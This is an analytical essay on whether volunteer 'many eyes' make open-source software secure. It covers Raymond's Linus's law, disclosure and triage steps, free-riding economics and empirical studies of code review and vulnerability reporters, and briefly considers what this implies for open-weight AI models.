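# Volunteer security work in open-source software, and what it implies for open-weight AI models

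## What the "many eyes" claim says, and who does security work

Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Phones, web servers and banks all depend on it. Some programmers write it as part of a job and others as unpaid volunteers. Since the late 1990s, its defenders have argued that public code becomes secure because many people look at it, and some defenders of openly released AI models now argue the same. The claim is usually called Linus's law. Eric Raymond (1997) named it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

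### Two versions of Linus's law

Raymond wanted to explain how several thousand part-time programmers, scattered over the world and connected only by the internet, had produced Linux, a working operating system. He had thought only a small, closed team could do that well. Torvalds published new versions constantly, in the early days sometimes more than one a day, and treated users as fellow developers. Raymond concluded from this that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

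The essay gives a longer and more exact version just before it. Given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", Raymond wrote, nearly every problem "will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." (Beta-testers are users who try software before it is finished.) Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) pointed out that this version doesn't mention reading code, although the word "eyeballs" suggests it. Microsoft was selling a competing product, but it was right about the wording. Raymond's testers find bugs mostly by running the program, each in a slightly different way, so more testers put it under more kinds of strain.

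That works for bugs in general. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, and it may have no effect in ordinary use. Users will complain about a mail program that crashes every morning, but if the program would leak its passwords in response to a carefully malformed message, they have nothing to complain about until such a message arrives.

In a part of the essay added in 2000, Raymond explained why having more people should help with difficult bugs. One mistake in the code can produce many different symptoms, and several routes lead from the symptoms back to the mistake. A lone developer cannot tell in advance which routes are easy, but if many people try different ones at once, one of them will probably find an easy one, even if none of them is especially skilled. Raymond gave no formula, but if each of n people has an independent chance p of finding the cause, the chance that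 at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, five people have a chance of about 5%, and 300 people, roughly the peak membership of the testers' mailing list for Raymond's own mail program, have about 95%. Every user adds to n when everyday use triggers the bug, but when only a hostile input triggers it, as with some vulnerabilities, most users have a p of zero and adding more of them does not improve the chance of finding it.

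Raymond also had to explain who deals with what all these people find. The software engineer Fred Brooks had argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other, N(N − 1)/2, grows with the square of the headcount. For 300 people, that is 44,850 pairs. Raymond replied that an open-source project has a core of typically one to three developers and a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors, often hundreds of them. People in the halo send their reports and changes to the core and hardly need to talk to each other.

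This means that people in the halo rarely need to talk to each other, but everything they send goes to the same one to three people. Raymond thought this core could cope because the reports would be good. People who know the source code can point to the faulty line, while people who don't tend to describe symptoms and leave out what a developer would need to reproduce them. The long version of his claim therefore requires many testers, a fair number of them able to read code, and a core with time to act on what they send. A library that one person maintains without co-developers does not meet these conditions, however many computers run it. Microsoft made the point with a hypothetical comparison between an open project with five core developers and 20 users who help with the code, and a closed project with 50 developers and 50 testers. Each project has 500 active users. Openness alone is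 no reason to expect the open project to find and fix more bugs, and Raymond's long version does not imply that it would.

Raymond later helped extend the claim from bugs to security. A paper that the Linux company Red Hat commissioned from the security firm TruSecure presented "many eyeballs" as a theory of security because users can inspect the code. Microsoft replied that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone does. Raymond (2000) went further than Red Hat in *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity*. News services had just reported a back door, a hidden way past a program's security, that had apparently been in Microsoft's web server software for four years. Raymond wrote that a back door would be unlikely to last four days in the open-source web server Apache, and that neither Apache nor Linux would ever have one like it. Two days later, in *Designed for Insecurity — reprised*,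 Raymond (2000) conceded that one of the people behind the report had retracted it, but held that the general point stood.

Borland's database program InterBase provided a cleaner test the same year. Borland had built a back door into it some time between 1992 and 1994, and the back door stayed there for at least six years while the code was secret. Borland published the code in July 2000, and programmers working on it found the back door that December. This is decent evidence that open code exposes back doors, though the discovery took five months and came from people developing the program, not from casual readers of the code. The best-known contrary case is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL. In response to it, *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a Columbia University blog post, rejected the idea that open source is inherently more secure.

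Raymond first wrote, in the law named after Torvalds, that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who understands and fixes a problem is usually not the one who first identifies it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge." Raymond accepted the correction, adding that both parts tend to go quickly. Finding problems may no longer be the harder part. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), speaking for the widely used data-transfer tool curl, described reports that are easy to generate but take hours or days to judge, after which the fix is usually quick.

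### One flaw, five steps

Torvalds's division into finding and understanding is too coarse for security work, which has five steps: reading the code, finding a vulnerability, triage, writing the fix, and getting users to install it. Most of these steps follow *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, an American center that helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerabilities together. CERT/CC's phases run from discovery and reporting through validation, prioritization and remediation to public awareness and deployment. Because they start with discovery, they leave out the reading that comes before it. The many-eyes claim depends on that reading, which rarely leaves a record when the reader finds nothing.

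In a hypothetical example, dozens of mail programs include a library that reads calendar invitations. Its two unpaid maintainers have the authority to accept changes and publish releases. Eight years ago, a contributor sent in code for handling event titles. Each invitation specifies the length of its title, and the code copies that many characters into a space with room for 256, without checking that they will fit. A longer title therefore overwrites the memory next to that space, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters well can take control of the mail program.

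One of the maintainers did read the change before accepting it, to check that titles came out properly, and they did. Over the years other programmers opened the same file, nearly all of them to add something. Programmers look at source code mostly for their own benefit, according to Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*. In it, the security specialist John Viega recalled that users of the mailing-list program Mailman each assumed someone else had checked it for security holes, when no one had.

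Then a student who has learned to look for unchecked lengths spends a weekend with the calendar library and builds an invitation whose long title crashes it. No user had seen this happen because real events have short titles. The student writes to the maintainers in private, which makes the student a reporter, a person or organization that tells a project about a vulnerability, whether or not they help fix it. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for maintainers by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, distinguishes reporters who use the software, or work for someone who does, from outside researchers. Users have a reason to stay involved until the problem is fixed. Researchers may also want to stay involved, or may just report the problem and leave, as the student does because of exams.

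The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. One of the maintainers has to reproduce the crash, work out whether an attacker could do worse than crash the program, and find out which releases contain the faulty code. It also matters whether mail programs read an invitation on arrival or only when the user opens it. Triage takes two evenings in this case, and the report is at least genuine. For larger projects, OpenSSF recommends a team of three to seven people to manage such reports. In a project with one to five maintainers, they may have to do that work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

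The fix is one line that rejects any title too long for the space, but the work around it takes longer. The maintainers write and test the change in private, because an attacker who saw it early could work out the flaw from it. OpenSSF warns that fewer people can then test the fix, so it may not fix the problem or may break something else. The maintainers also search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and request a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

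When the two maintainers publish the new release, no user is safer yet. The makers of each mail program have to include the new version in their own release, and then their users have to update. In CERT/CC's table of roles, only the people who run the software are responsible for deployment. A fix can also be held up before it reaches them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's research into security fixes that are present on a project's main branch, its current working copy, but missing from a released version. If the two maintainers had repaired only the working copy, everyone on last year's release would have stayed exposed, and attackers could have seen the repair.

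More people looking at the calendar library might have found the flaw in less than eight years. The maintainer would still have spent two evenings on it, and a third if several people had reported it.

### Who counts as a volunteer

Many real people are harder to classify than the two maintainers and the student. Someone at a company that distributes Linux may patch the company's own copy of the calendar library. That person has full authority over the copy but is not a maintainer of the library. A maintainer who discovers a flaw in the project's code is also the person reporting it, and OpenSSF advises following basically the same process as for an outsider's report, including public disclosure.

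A volunteer is someone whom nobody pays for the work in question. A company-paid developer contributes to an open-source project as part of a paid job. Suppose a bank uses the calendar library, and one of its programmers repairs a flaw during office hours and sends the repair to the project. The programmer is not a volunteer, even though the project pays nothing and may well regard the repair as a gift. The ILO, the United Nations' labor agency, excludes from volunteer work anything people do for others during their working time, or during paid time off that an employer grants for it. If the same programmer sends another repair on a Saturday, unasked and unpaid, that is volunteer work, though the maintainers may be unable to tell the two repairs apart.

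If one of the unpaid maintainers receives a single grant of $5,000, their status as a volunteer depends on what the grant is for. ESCWA's *Volunteer work*, a glossary entry from a United Nations regional commission that draws on the ILO, does not count gifts, meals or travel allowances as wages. So if the $5,000 is a thank-you with no task attached, the maintainer remains a volunteer. If it pays for a security review of the library, the maintainer is a paid worker during the review and a volunteer again afterwards, because the label applies to the work being done.

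This matters because a project can be open, closely watched and quick to fix its flaws with hardly any volunteer work, so a good security record does not by itself show what volunteers will do. Nobody can give volunteers orders, either. Raymond thought command "effectively impossible" among them, and wrote that they work on problems that interest them and for a reputation among their peers. Working on eight-year-old code for calendar titles is not very interesting and does little for a reputation.

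### From software to open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, but usually not its training data. A safeguard is training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computer. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the safety report's 2026 edition, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

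Before counting on volunteers to make such models safer, it helps to know which of the five steps they have done for software, and under what conditions. If volunteers have mostly found flaws while paid staff did the triage and wrote the fixes, then publishing a model's weights is a reason to expect reports of harmful behavior, but a much weaker reason to expect fixes.

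## What economic theory predicts about unpaid security work

Raymond's argument for many testers implies that if each of n people has a chance p of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For vulnerabilities this leaves out a step, because most users of a program never open its source code. If each user has a chance q of reading the relevant code, and p is now the chance that someone who reads it spots the flaw, then the chance that at least one of n users finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

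Suppose 1,000 programmers use the calendar library, and anyone who reads the file with the missing length check has a 20% chance of noticing the flaw. If one in a hundred users reads the file, the chance that someone finds the flaw is 86%. If one in a thousand does, the chance is 18%. It is still 18% with 100,000 users if only one in 100,000 reads the file. The chance depends on the expected number of readers, qn, which is ten in the first case and one in the other two.

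### Many users, few readers

The formula assumes that readers succeed or fail independently. If all ten readers learned from the same textbook and look for the same mistakes, either all of them see the flaw or none does. The chance of finding it then drops from 86% to 20%, the same as for one reader. Real readers fall somewhere in between. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson noted in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that a program can seem very reliable after long testing by one person and then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it.

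Some of the evidence that new people bring new skills comes from paid work. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting valid vulnerabilities. The number of bugs found grew with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one program and then did better by moving to another. Part of the correlation may exist because programs with many easy bugs attract more researchers. These researchers had all come to search for bugs, so the result shows what readers achieve but not how many users become readers.

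There are reasons to expect both p and q to be low. *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror, argued that understanding someone else's code is harder than writing your own, and that only a tiny fraction of programmers know enough about security to audit code. In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) argued for publishing source code but acknowledged that publication does not guarantee that any qualified person will look at it, while attackers surely will.

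### Why nobody pays for the audit

If a smaller share of users read a program's code as it becomes popular, the usual economic explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to provide it. Suppose ten firms use the calendar library, and a $50,000 security audit of it would be worth $20,000 to each firm. Together the firms would gain $200,000, four times the cost of the audit. But a firm that paid for the whole audit itself would lose $30,000, so no firm pays for it.

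If the ten firms split the bill equally, each would pay $5,000 and come out $15,000 ahead. But each would gain the full $20,000 if the other nine paid instead. For this reason, Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, expected company subsidies for open source to stay limited unless the firms that benefit organized a consortium. The industry tried such a consortium after Heartbleed.

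Smaller jobs cause a different problem. Suppose a weekend of reading costs $500 of someone's time and is worth $2,000 to every user, including that person. Anyone would do the job if they knew nobody else would. Diekmann (1985) called this situation the *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A user who volunteers comes out $1,500 ahead for certain, while a user who waits gains $2,000 unless everyone else waits too. The two options have equal expected value when there is a one-in-four chance that everyone else waits. If the users can't coordinate and all behave alike, each of the n users therefore volunteers with probability 1 − (1/4)^(1/(n − 1)).

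With two users, each volunteers 75% of the time, and the job gets done 94% of the time. With ten users, the figures are 14% and 79%, and with 1,000 they are 0.14% and 75%. The share of users who volunteer falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of users, the same pattern that kept the chance of detection at 18%. In laboratory versions of the game, volunteering has not always fallen steadily as groups grew, so these numbers are at best a rough guide. The economist Mancur Olson was more pessimistic about large groups in general. *Let George Do It* quotes him as writing that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of a shared good.

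Raymond answered the free-rider objection in *The Inverse Commons*. He argued that people need solutions on time, so someone bothered enough by a bug will fix it without waiting for others, and then it doesn't matter that everyone else is a free rider. That person gains nothing by keeping the fix private, because it is hard to sell and they would have to fit it into every new release by hand. Raymond admitted that unpaid work might be in short supply but denied that the shortage grows with the number of users.

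This explains well why people fix bugs that get in their way and why they give away fixes they have already written. It explains less well why they would fix vulnerabilities, which often bother nobody until an attack.

### Varian's three cases

Who does the work also depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount of a shared good is not always the sum of what each person puts in. The economist Hal Varian (2004) applied this to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Each participant i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works, P(F), rises with the combined effort F, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Participant i chooses xᵢ to maximize P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

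Varian illustrated the three cases with a city's defenses. In the total-effort case, the strength of a wall depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

A participant wants F to rise until one more unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs, or vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ. Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), effort costs 1 per unit, and a working system is worth 20 to firm A and 5 to firm B. Firm A then wants 3.0 units of effort, which give a 95% chance that the system works. Firm B wants only 1.6 units, which give an 80% chance.

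| Case | What counts | Who works | Who free-rides | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of efforts | Firm A, 3.0 units | Firm B | 95% |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Both firms, 1.6 units each | Neither, but B holds A back | 80% at best |
| Best shot | The largest effort | Firm A, 3.0 units | Firm B | 95% |

The weakest-link figure is a best case because neither firm gains by doing more than the other, so if both do nothing, neither has a reason to start.

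Adding participants tends to raise reliability when it depends on everyone's combined effort, because a newcomer may care more about the system, or find the work easier, than anyone already there. If the newcomers are no different from the rest, reliability stays the same, even though more people would now benefit from more effort. When reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, adding participants tends to lower it, because each newcomer may be the one who cares least.

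### Which case fits each step

Reading code is mostly a total-effort task, because the hours different people spend on it add up, as long as they don't all choose the same files. For such tasks, Varian's model predicts that the user with the most at stake relative to cost does the reading and the rest rely on it. Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot task, because one skilled searcher is enough, and further reports of the same flaw only add work for the maintainers. Finding all the flaws in a large program is closer to total effort, since Maillart and colleagues observed that no single researcher found most of a program's bugs.

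Triage is the hardest step to classify. Total effort fits better than best shot, because maintainers usually face a queue of reports, and how fast the queue shrinks depends on the total hours people put in. Best shot would suit a single report, which one sound judgment settles. Only a few people can contribute those hours, because a project has to trust whoever sees its unpublished flaws. The calendar library could gain 100,000 users without gaining anyone able to do triage. The model predicts that whichever of the library's two maintainers cares more, or finds the work easier, will end up doing all of it.

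The time spent checking reports for each real flaw found depends heavily on how many reports are genuine. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, counted the cost of generating possible findings separately from the cost of checking them, proving their impact, preparing a fix and getting it released. Suppose 100 reports arrive and each takes two hours to check. If ten are genuine, the project spends 20 hours per real flaw. If two are genuine, it spends 100. Making reports cheaper to produce doesn't reduce those hours, and when reporters skip the checking, maintainers have to do it.

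Writing the fix is a best-shot problem, because users need one correct fix and several half-working ones can't replace it. Someone who already knows the code can write it with the least effort, and in a small project that person is usually a maintainer.

Getting users to install the fix is a weakest-link problem. If the maintainers, the maker of the mail program or the user does nothing, the others' work is wasted. A company's network has the same problem, because an attacker may need only one computer that still runs the old version. The problem applies much less to unrelated home users, who each protect themselves by updating.

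Publishing code therefore helps most with finding flaws, because a larger crowd is more likely to include one excellent searcher. It helps little with triage unless some of the crowd become trusted maintainers, and it can't make users install fixes.

### What volunteers get out of it

Varian's model takes each person's benefits as given. Lerner and Tirole asked what those benefits are for an unpaid open-source programmer, and studied four projects: Linux, the Apache web server, the programming language Perl and the mail program Sendmail. They doubted that altruism explained much, since many of the beneficiaries are large companies and altruism plays no major role in other industries.

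Lerner and Tirole described two immediate benefits. Programmers may need the software themselves, and the founders of three of the four projects had started from a problem in their day jobs. Programmers may also enjoy the work more than the tasks their employer assigns. The other benefits come later, as job offers, access to investors or the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole called these the signaling incentive because they all depend on showing other people what you can do. The incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent.

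Finding a serious vulnerability does well on all of these. The finder often gets public credit, and Maillart and colleagues noted that discovering a rare or critical bug can help make a career. A weekend of careful reading that turns up nothing earns no credit, though it may have taken just as much skill. Triage earns little credit either, because it happens in private and a maintainer who correctly rejects a false report has nothing to show an employer.

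Lerner and Tirole expected signaling to be weak for similar work, such as technical support and keeping new versions compatible with old ones. They mentioned the Perl Institute, whose purpose was to get less glamorous tasks such as documentation done. It failed, though they thought the personalities involved might have been the reason.

Need is the motive most likely to lead people to do triage. A company that sells a mail program wants to know quickly whether a report about the calendar library is real, but it pays the programmer who finds out. Volunteers are left with enjoyment, which triage rarely offers, and a sense of duty to the project. Anderson mentioned a more hopeful argument by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, that a large community may include people willing to do almost any kind of work for very little. That could well be true of reading code, but someone doing triage would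 also have to earn the maintainers' trust.

Reputation can even attract too much of some kinds of work. *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods* (Sacks, 2021) models people who want to contribute more than their peers, and who can end up contributing more than is good for the group. In software, the extra work may be features that make a program harder to learn. A project could have plenty of volunteers to write new features, each of which may introduce flaws, and hardly any to check for those flaws.

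Signaling also requires an audience, which AI tools may reduce by choosing and using libraries for programmers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models this change and predicts that if developers' returns come entirely from users' direct attention, open source will collapse as nearly everyone adopts such tools. That assumption is extreme, because many contributors earn a salary, but it is closer to the truth for volunteers who work for recognition.

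### Does openness help attackers just as much?

Attackers can read public code too. Anderson showed that, under ideal conditions, openness helps them exactly as much as it helps defenders.

In models of how software becomes more reliable, testers tend to find the easy bugs first, so each further hour of testing achieves less. After t hours of testing and repair, a large program still fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then count as only t/λ, and the bugs they leave behind would cause failures at a rate of λK/t for someone who had the source. An attacker without the source succeeds at 1/λ of that rate, which is K/t, the same as if the source were open.

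If λ = 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the source are as effective as 2,000 hours with it. The program's failure rate is then five times as high as it would be after 10,000 hours with the source, but the attacker, who also lacks the source, works at a fifth of the speed.

The result holds only if a program has many statistically independent bugs, testers come across them at random, and developers fix each bug as soon as someone finds it. Anderson listed many ways in which the real world differs. Repairs are often slow. According to one study Anderson cited, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. Attention is not random either. Security failures often occur in boring parts of a program, such as the code that handles errors or controls devices. Volunteers generally fix what irritates them, while a hostile government can pay people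 to study the boring parts.

A large number of rare bugs also favors the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 0.1%.

Other differences favor openness. Programmers may take more care if they expect others to read their code, and users of open systems may be better at reporting problems. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. This is weak evidence, since the number of reports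 also depends on who is looking and how hard. Hoepman and Jacobs pointed out that only the producer of a closed program can release a fix, while users of an open one can fix it themselves or hire a reviewer of their choice.

Free-riding gives attackers a further advantage. An attacker keeps the proceeds of an attack, while a firm that pays for an audit shares the benefit with every other user. In Varian's model of attack and defense, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to potential gain is lower than the attacker's. An attacker who must spend $50,000 to make $100,000 has a ratio of 0.5. The audit has a ratio of 2.5 for any one of the ten firms, but 0.25 for all ten together. By this rough test, the ten firms could deter the attacker together, but none could alone.

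Anderson thought it would take data to find out which of these effects matter most, and suggested studying programs whose code had split into an open version and a closed one.

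## What code records and review experiments show

A software project's version control system stores every change to the code with its date and author. Many projects also keep records of their code reviews, in which other developers read a change before the project accepts it. Researchers can link these records to CVEs to check whether code that more people work on has fewer vulnerabilities.

### Files that many people change

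*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested Linus's law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Meneely and Williams suggested that a project can have too many developers.

In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely (2011) repeated the analysis with more data, covering 16 months of kernel development and the vulnerabilities reported over the following five years. Among files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But few files had that many developers, so those files made up only 9.5% of the vulnerable files, or about 27 out of 284. Meneely and Williams (2010) also found the pattern in the programming language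 PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

These studies count authors rather than readers, so this result doesn't refute Linus's law. In Meneely's data, a developer is someone whose change to the file appears in the version control records. Someone who reads the whole file, finds nothing wrong and changes nothing doesn't appear there. In the calendar library, every programmer who added a feature to the faulty file would count as a developer of that file, though none of them had looked for missing length checks.

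Differences in how often files change also confound the comparison. Files at the center of the kernel change often, and each change can introduce a flaw. Suppose every change has a 1% chance of adding a vulnerability, no matter who makes it. A file with four changes then has a 4% chance of containing one, and a file with 40 changes has a 33% chance. The second file will usually have more authors too, although in this example the number of authors doesn't affect the risk.

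The real files fit this explanation fairly well. Vulnerable kernel files had an average of 14.2 changes, and the other files had 4.0. The number of changes also predicted which files were vulnerable about as well as the number of authors did. In PHP, 47% of the files with at least 33 changes were vulnerable, compared with 42% of the files with at least nine authors. Separating the two effects would require comparing files with the same number of changes but different numbers of authors, and the 16-fold figure does not come from such a comparison.

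Having many authors work on a file may still do some harm, because each of them is new to it at first. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that contributed to them. A change was twice as likely to be one of these if its author was new to the code.

Counts of known vulnerabilities also depend on where people have looked. A file counts as vulnerable only if someone has found a flaw in it, which is why Meneely called the other files "neutral" rather than safe. If people looking for flaws after the release concentrated on the busiest files, those files would have more known vulnerabilities even if they contained no more flaws than the rest. Their success in finding flaws could then be mistaken for evidence against the "many eyes" argument.

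One of Meneely and Williams's results does support Raymond. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if they had been changed by separate groups of developers who otherwise worked on different things. Meneely's explanation was that such groups don't check each other's work, so the file doesn't benefit from their different perspectives. The records are also useful for deciding where to look for vulnerabilities. A statistical model using four measures of developer activity flagged 5.3% of the kernel's files, including 31.6% of the vulnerable ones.

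### More reviewers, or better ones

Counting reviewers comes closer to what Raymond had in mind. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analyzed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously reviewed vulnerability fixes.

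The first of these results doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm, because developers ask more colleagues to review complicated changes that worry them, and such changes probably contain more flaws to begin with. File size captures only part of that difference. To measure the effect of an extra reviewer, a project would have to assign reviewers at random.

Differences in p, the chance that someone who reads the code spots the flaw, could explain the second result. If ten reviewers each have an independent 2% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. A single reviewer with a 30% chance is more likely to spot it than all ten together. Here too the data show only a correlation, since experienced reviewers may have worked on different kinds of files.

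Reviewing experience is apparently no substitute for security experience. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that had caught a vulnerability with reviews that had missed one in Chromium OS, the open-source operating system related to the browser. Developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability, perhaps because they get the hardest changes or hurry through the many they have to read. Reviews were also less likely to catch a vulnerability if the change involved many files or directories. The study included only reviews of code with a vulnerability that someone eventually noticed, so it can't show how often reviewers miss flaws overall.

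The same caution applies to *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016), which covers 114 security issues that Chromium's reviewers had raised and 71 that they had missed. Reviewers raised 62% of the issues in this sample, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share they catch in general, because the researchers assembled the two sets separately and nobody knows how many issues both the reviewers and later searchers overlooked.

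In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) compared 374,686 bugs in the Chromium browser with 703 of its vulnerabilities. Files with many bugs before a release were only slightly more likely to have vulnerabilities after it, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. This weakens the case for extending Raymond's argument from bugs to security, because testers who find the buggiest parts of a program haven't necessarily found the most dangerous ones.

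*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) summarizes other research that reached more favorable conclusions about review. Thompson and Wagner studied more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces the number of security bugs. Several other studies found that more reviews and more reviewers made software more secure, which contradicts the Chromium result. The studies disagree partly because they measure different effects. A project can gain a lot by having someone review each change and very little by adding a fifth reviewer, and a comparison across thousands of projects mostly measures the first effect.

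Steady growth may help too. Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011) followed a large Cisco networking product for five years. Larger teams and steady growth went with better quality later on, while accelerating growth went with worse quality. But the developers were company employees working on closed software, and the study measured failures in general, not vulnerabilities.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

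Most volunteers who look for flaws never take part in a project's reviews. They are more likely to resemble the student in the calendar example, who submitted a single report. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) collected the names of everyone they could find who was credited with reporting a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, PHP or Mozilla's programs, which include Firefox. They identified 2,193 reporters, of whom 2,060 were individuals and the rest teams or organizations. These reporters accounted for 4,756 CVEs, or 84% of the four projects' total.

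| Project | CVEs | Concentration of reports | CVEs linked to a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 2,195 | 22% of reporters made 78% of reports | 27–55% |
| Apache | 249 | 41% of reporters made 59% of reports | 6% |
| PHP | 638 | 30% of reporters made 70% of reports | 22–33% |
| Linux kernel | 2,566 | 28% of reporters made 72% of reports | 0–2% |

Across the four projects combined, about 20% of the reporters made 80% of the reports. Mozilla relies most on a productive core, and its ten most productive reporters typically stayed active for more than eight years, compared with three years for the kernel's top ten.

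The rest of the reports come from many people who each report only a few flaws. For Mozilla and the kernel, roughly half of each year's reporters were reporting for the first time, or 40 to 90 people per project. These newcomers probably account for less than half of the reports, since many of them report only one flaw. About 65% of the individual reporters had never contributed code to any of the four projects. This is the best evidence in the code records for Linus's law as most people understand it, because it shows that strangers look at the code of famous projects and find vulnerabilities.

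They also look for different things. Many people with more than 20 reports concentrated on one kind of flaw, such as mistakes in handling memory or in checking permissions. Very few reporters, only 83, found vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects. Specialization supports the many-eyes claim, but a project can't assume that the experts who search Firefox will ever search its code.

It is much harder to tell how many of these reporters were volunteers. Someone who receives a bug bounty for a report is not a volunteer for that report. The lower bounty figures in the table count only the CVEs that the researchers could confirm were paid, while the higher figures count every CVE from anyone who had ever received a bounty. Even by the higher estimate, nearly all of the kernel's reports came without a bounty.

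Employment accounts for more of the reports. About half of all reports came from people who stated an affiliation. Mozilla's own staff reported 33% of its CVEs, while insiders reported less than 10% in each of the other projects. Google and the Chinese company Tencent were the largest outside contributors to Mozilla's reports, and Google, Red Hat and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 were prominent among contributors to the kernel's.

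The other half of the reports did not necessarily come from volunteers. The researchers searched for online professional profiles only for the 100 most productive reporters, and confirmed profiles for 47 of them. A security consultant who reported two flaws on a client's behalf and gave only a name would count as unaffiliated. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought that the kernel's many unaffiliated reports might point to volunteers, but that is only a possibility. The count could also miss volunteer work, because a Google engineer may have found a flaw in their free time.

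The study covers only reports that led to a CVE, so it can't show how many people searched and found nothing, how many false reports the projects had to reject, or who did the triage and wrote the fixes. It also provides little evidence about ordinary software, because these are four of the largest and best-known open-source projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues warned against using even the projects' popularity as a measure of how hard people search for vulnerabilities.

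### How long vulnerabilities last

If many people were examining the code well, vulnerabilities should not last long. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated vulnerability lifetimes, the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. They linked 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them, and could calculate lifetimes for 5,436.

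The date of a mistake is usually harder to find than the date of its fix. The researchers' program took the lines that each fix had removed, and the lines next to those it had added, and used the version control system to find when each had last been changed. It then took a weighted average of the dates. In the calendar library, the fix is one new line between two old ones. If one of the old lines is eight years old and the other was last changed two years ago, the program would estimate that the mistake had lasted five years when the true figure is eight.

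Single estimates are therefore unreliable, but the errors largely cancel out in large samples. For 1,171 CVEs, the researchers knew from other sources when the flaw had entered the code. The program overestimated the average lifetime of these flaws by 117 days. For an average over 100 vulnerabilities, the researchers estimated a margin of error of about 176 days either way.

The mean lifetime across all the projects was 1,501 days, or a little over four years. The mean was 758 days for Chromium (about two years), 1,733 days for the kernel (nearly five years), and 2,602 days for OpenSSL (about seven years). The network tool Tcpdump had the longest mean, at nearly nine years.

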